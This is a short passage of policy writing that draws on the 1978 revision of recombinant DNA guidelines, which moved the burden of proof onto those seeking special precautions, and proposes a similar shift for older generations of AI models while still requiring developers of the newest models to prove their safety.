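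A law can also shift the burden of proof. At first, biologists who wanted to combine DNA had to show that they could do it safely. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the revised guidelines of December 1978 suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them instead. Regulators could shift the burden in the same way for each generation of AI models after several years of use without serious harm, while still requiring developers of the newest models to prove that theirs are safe.
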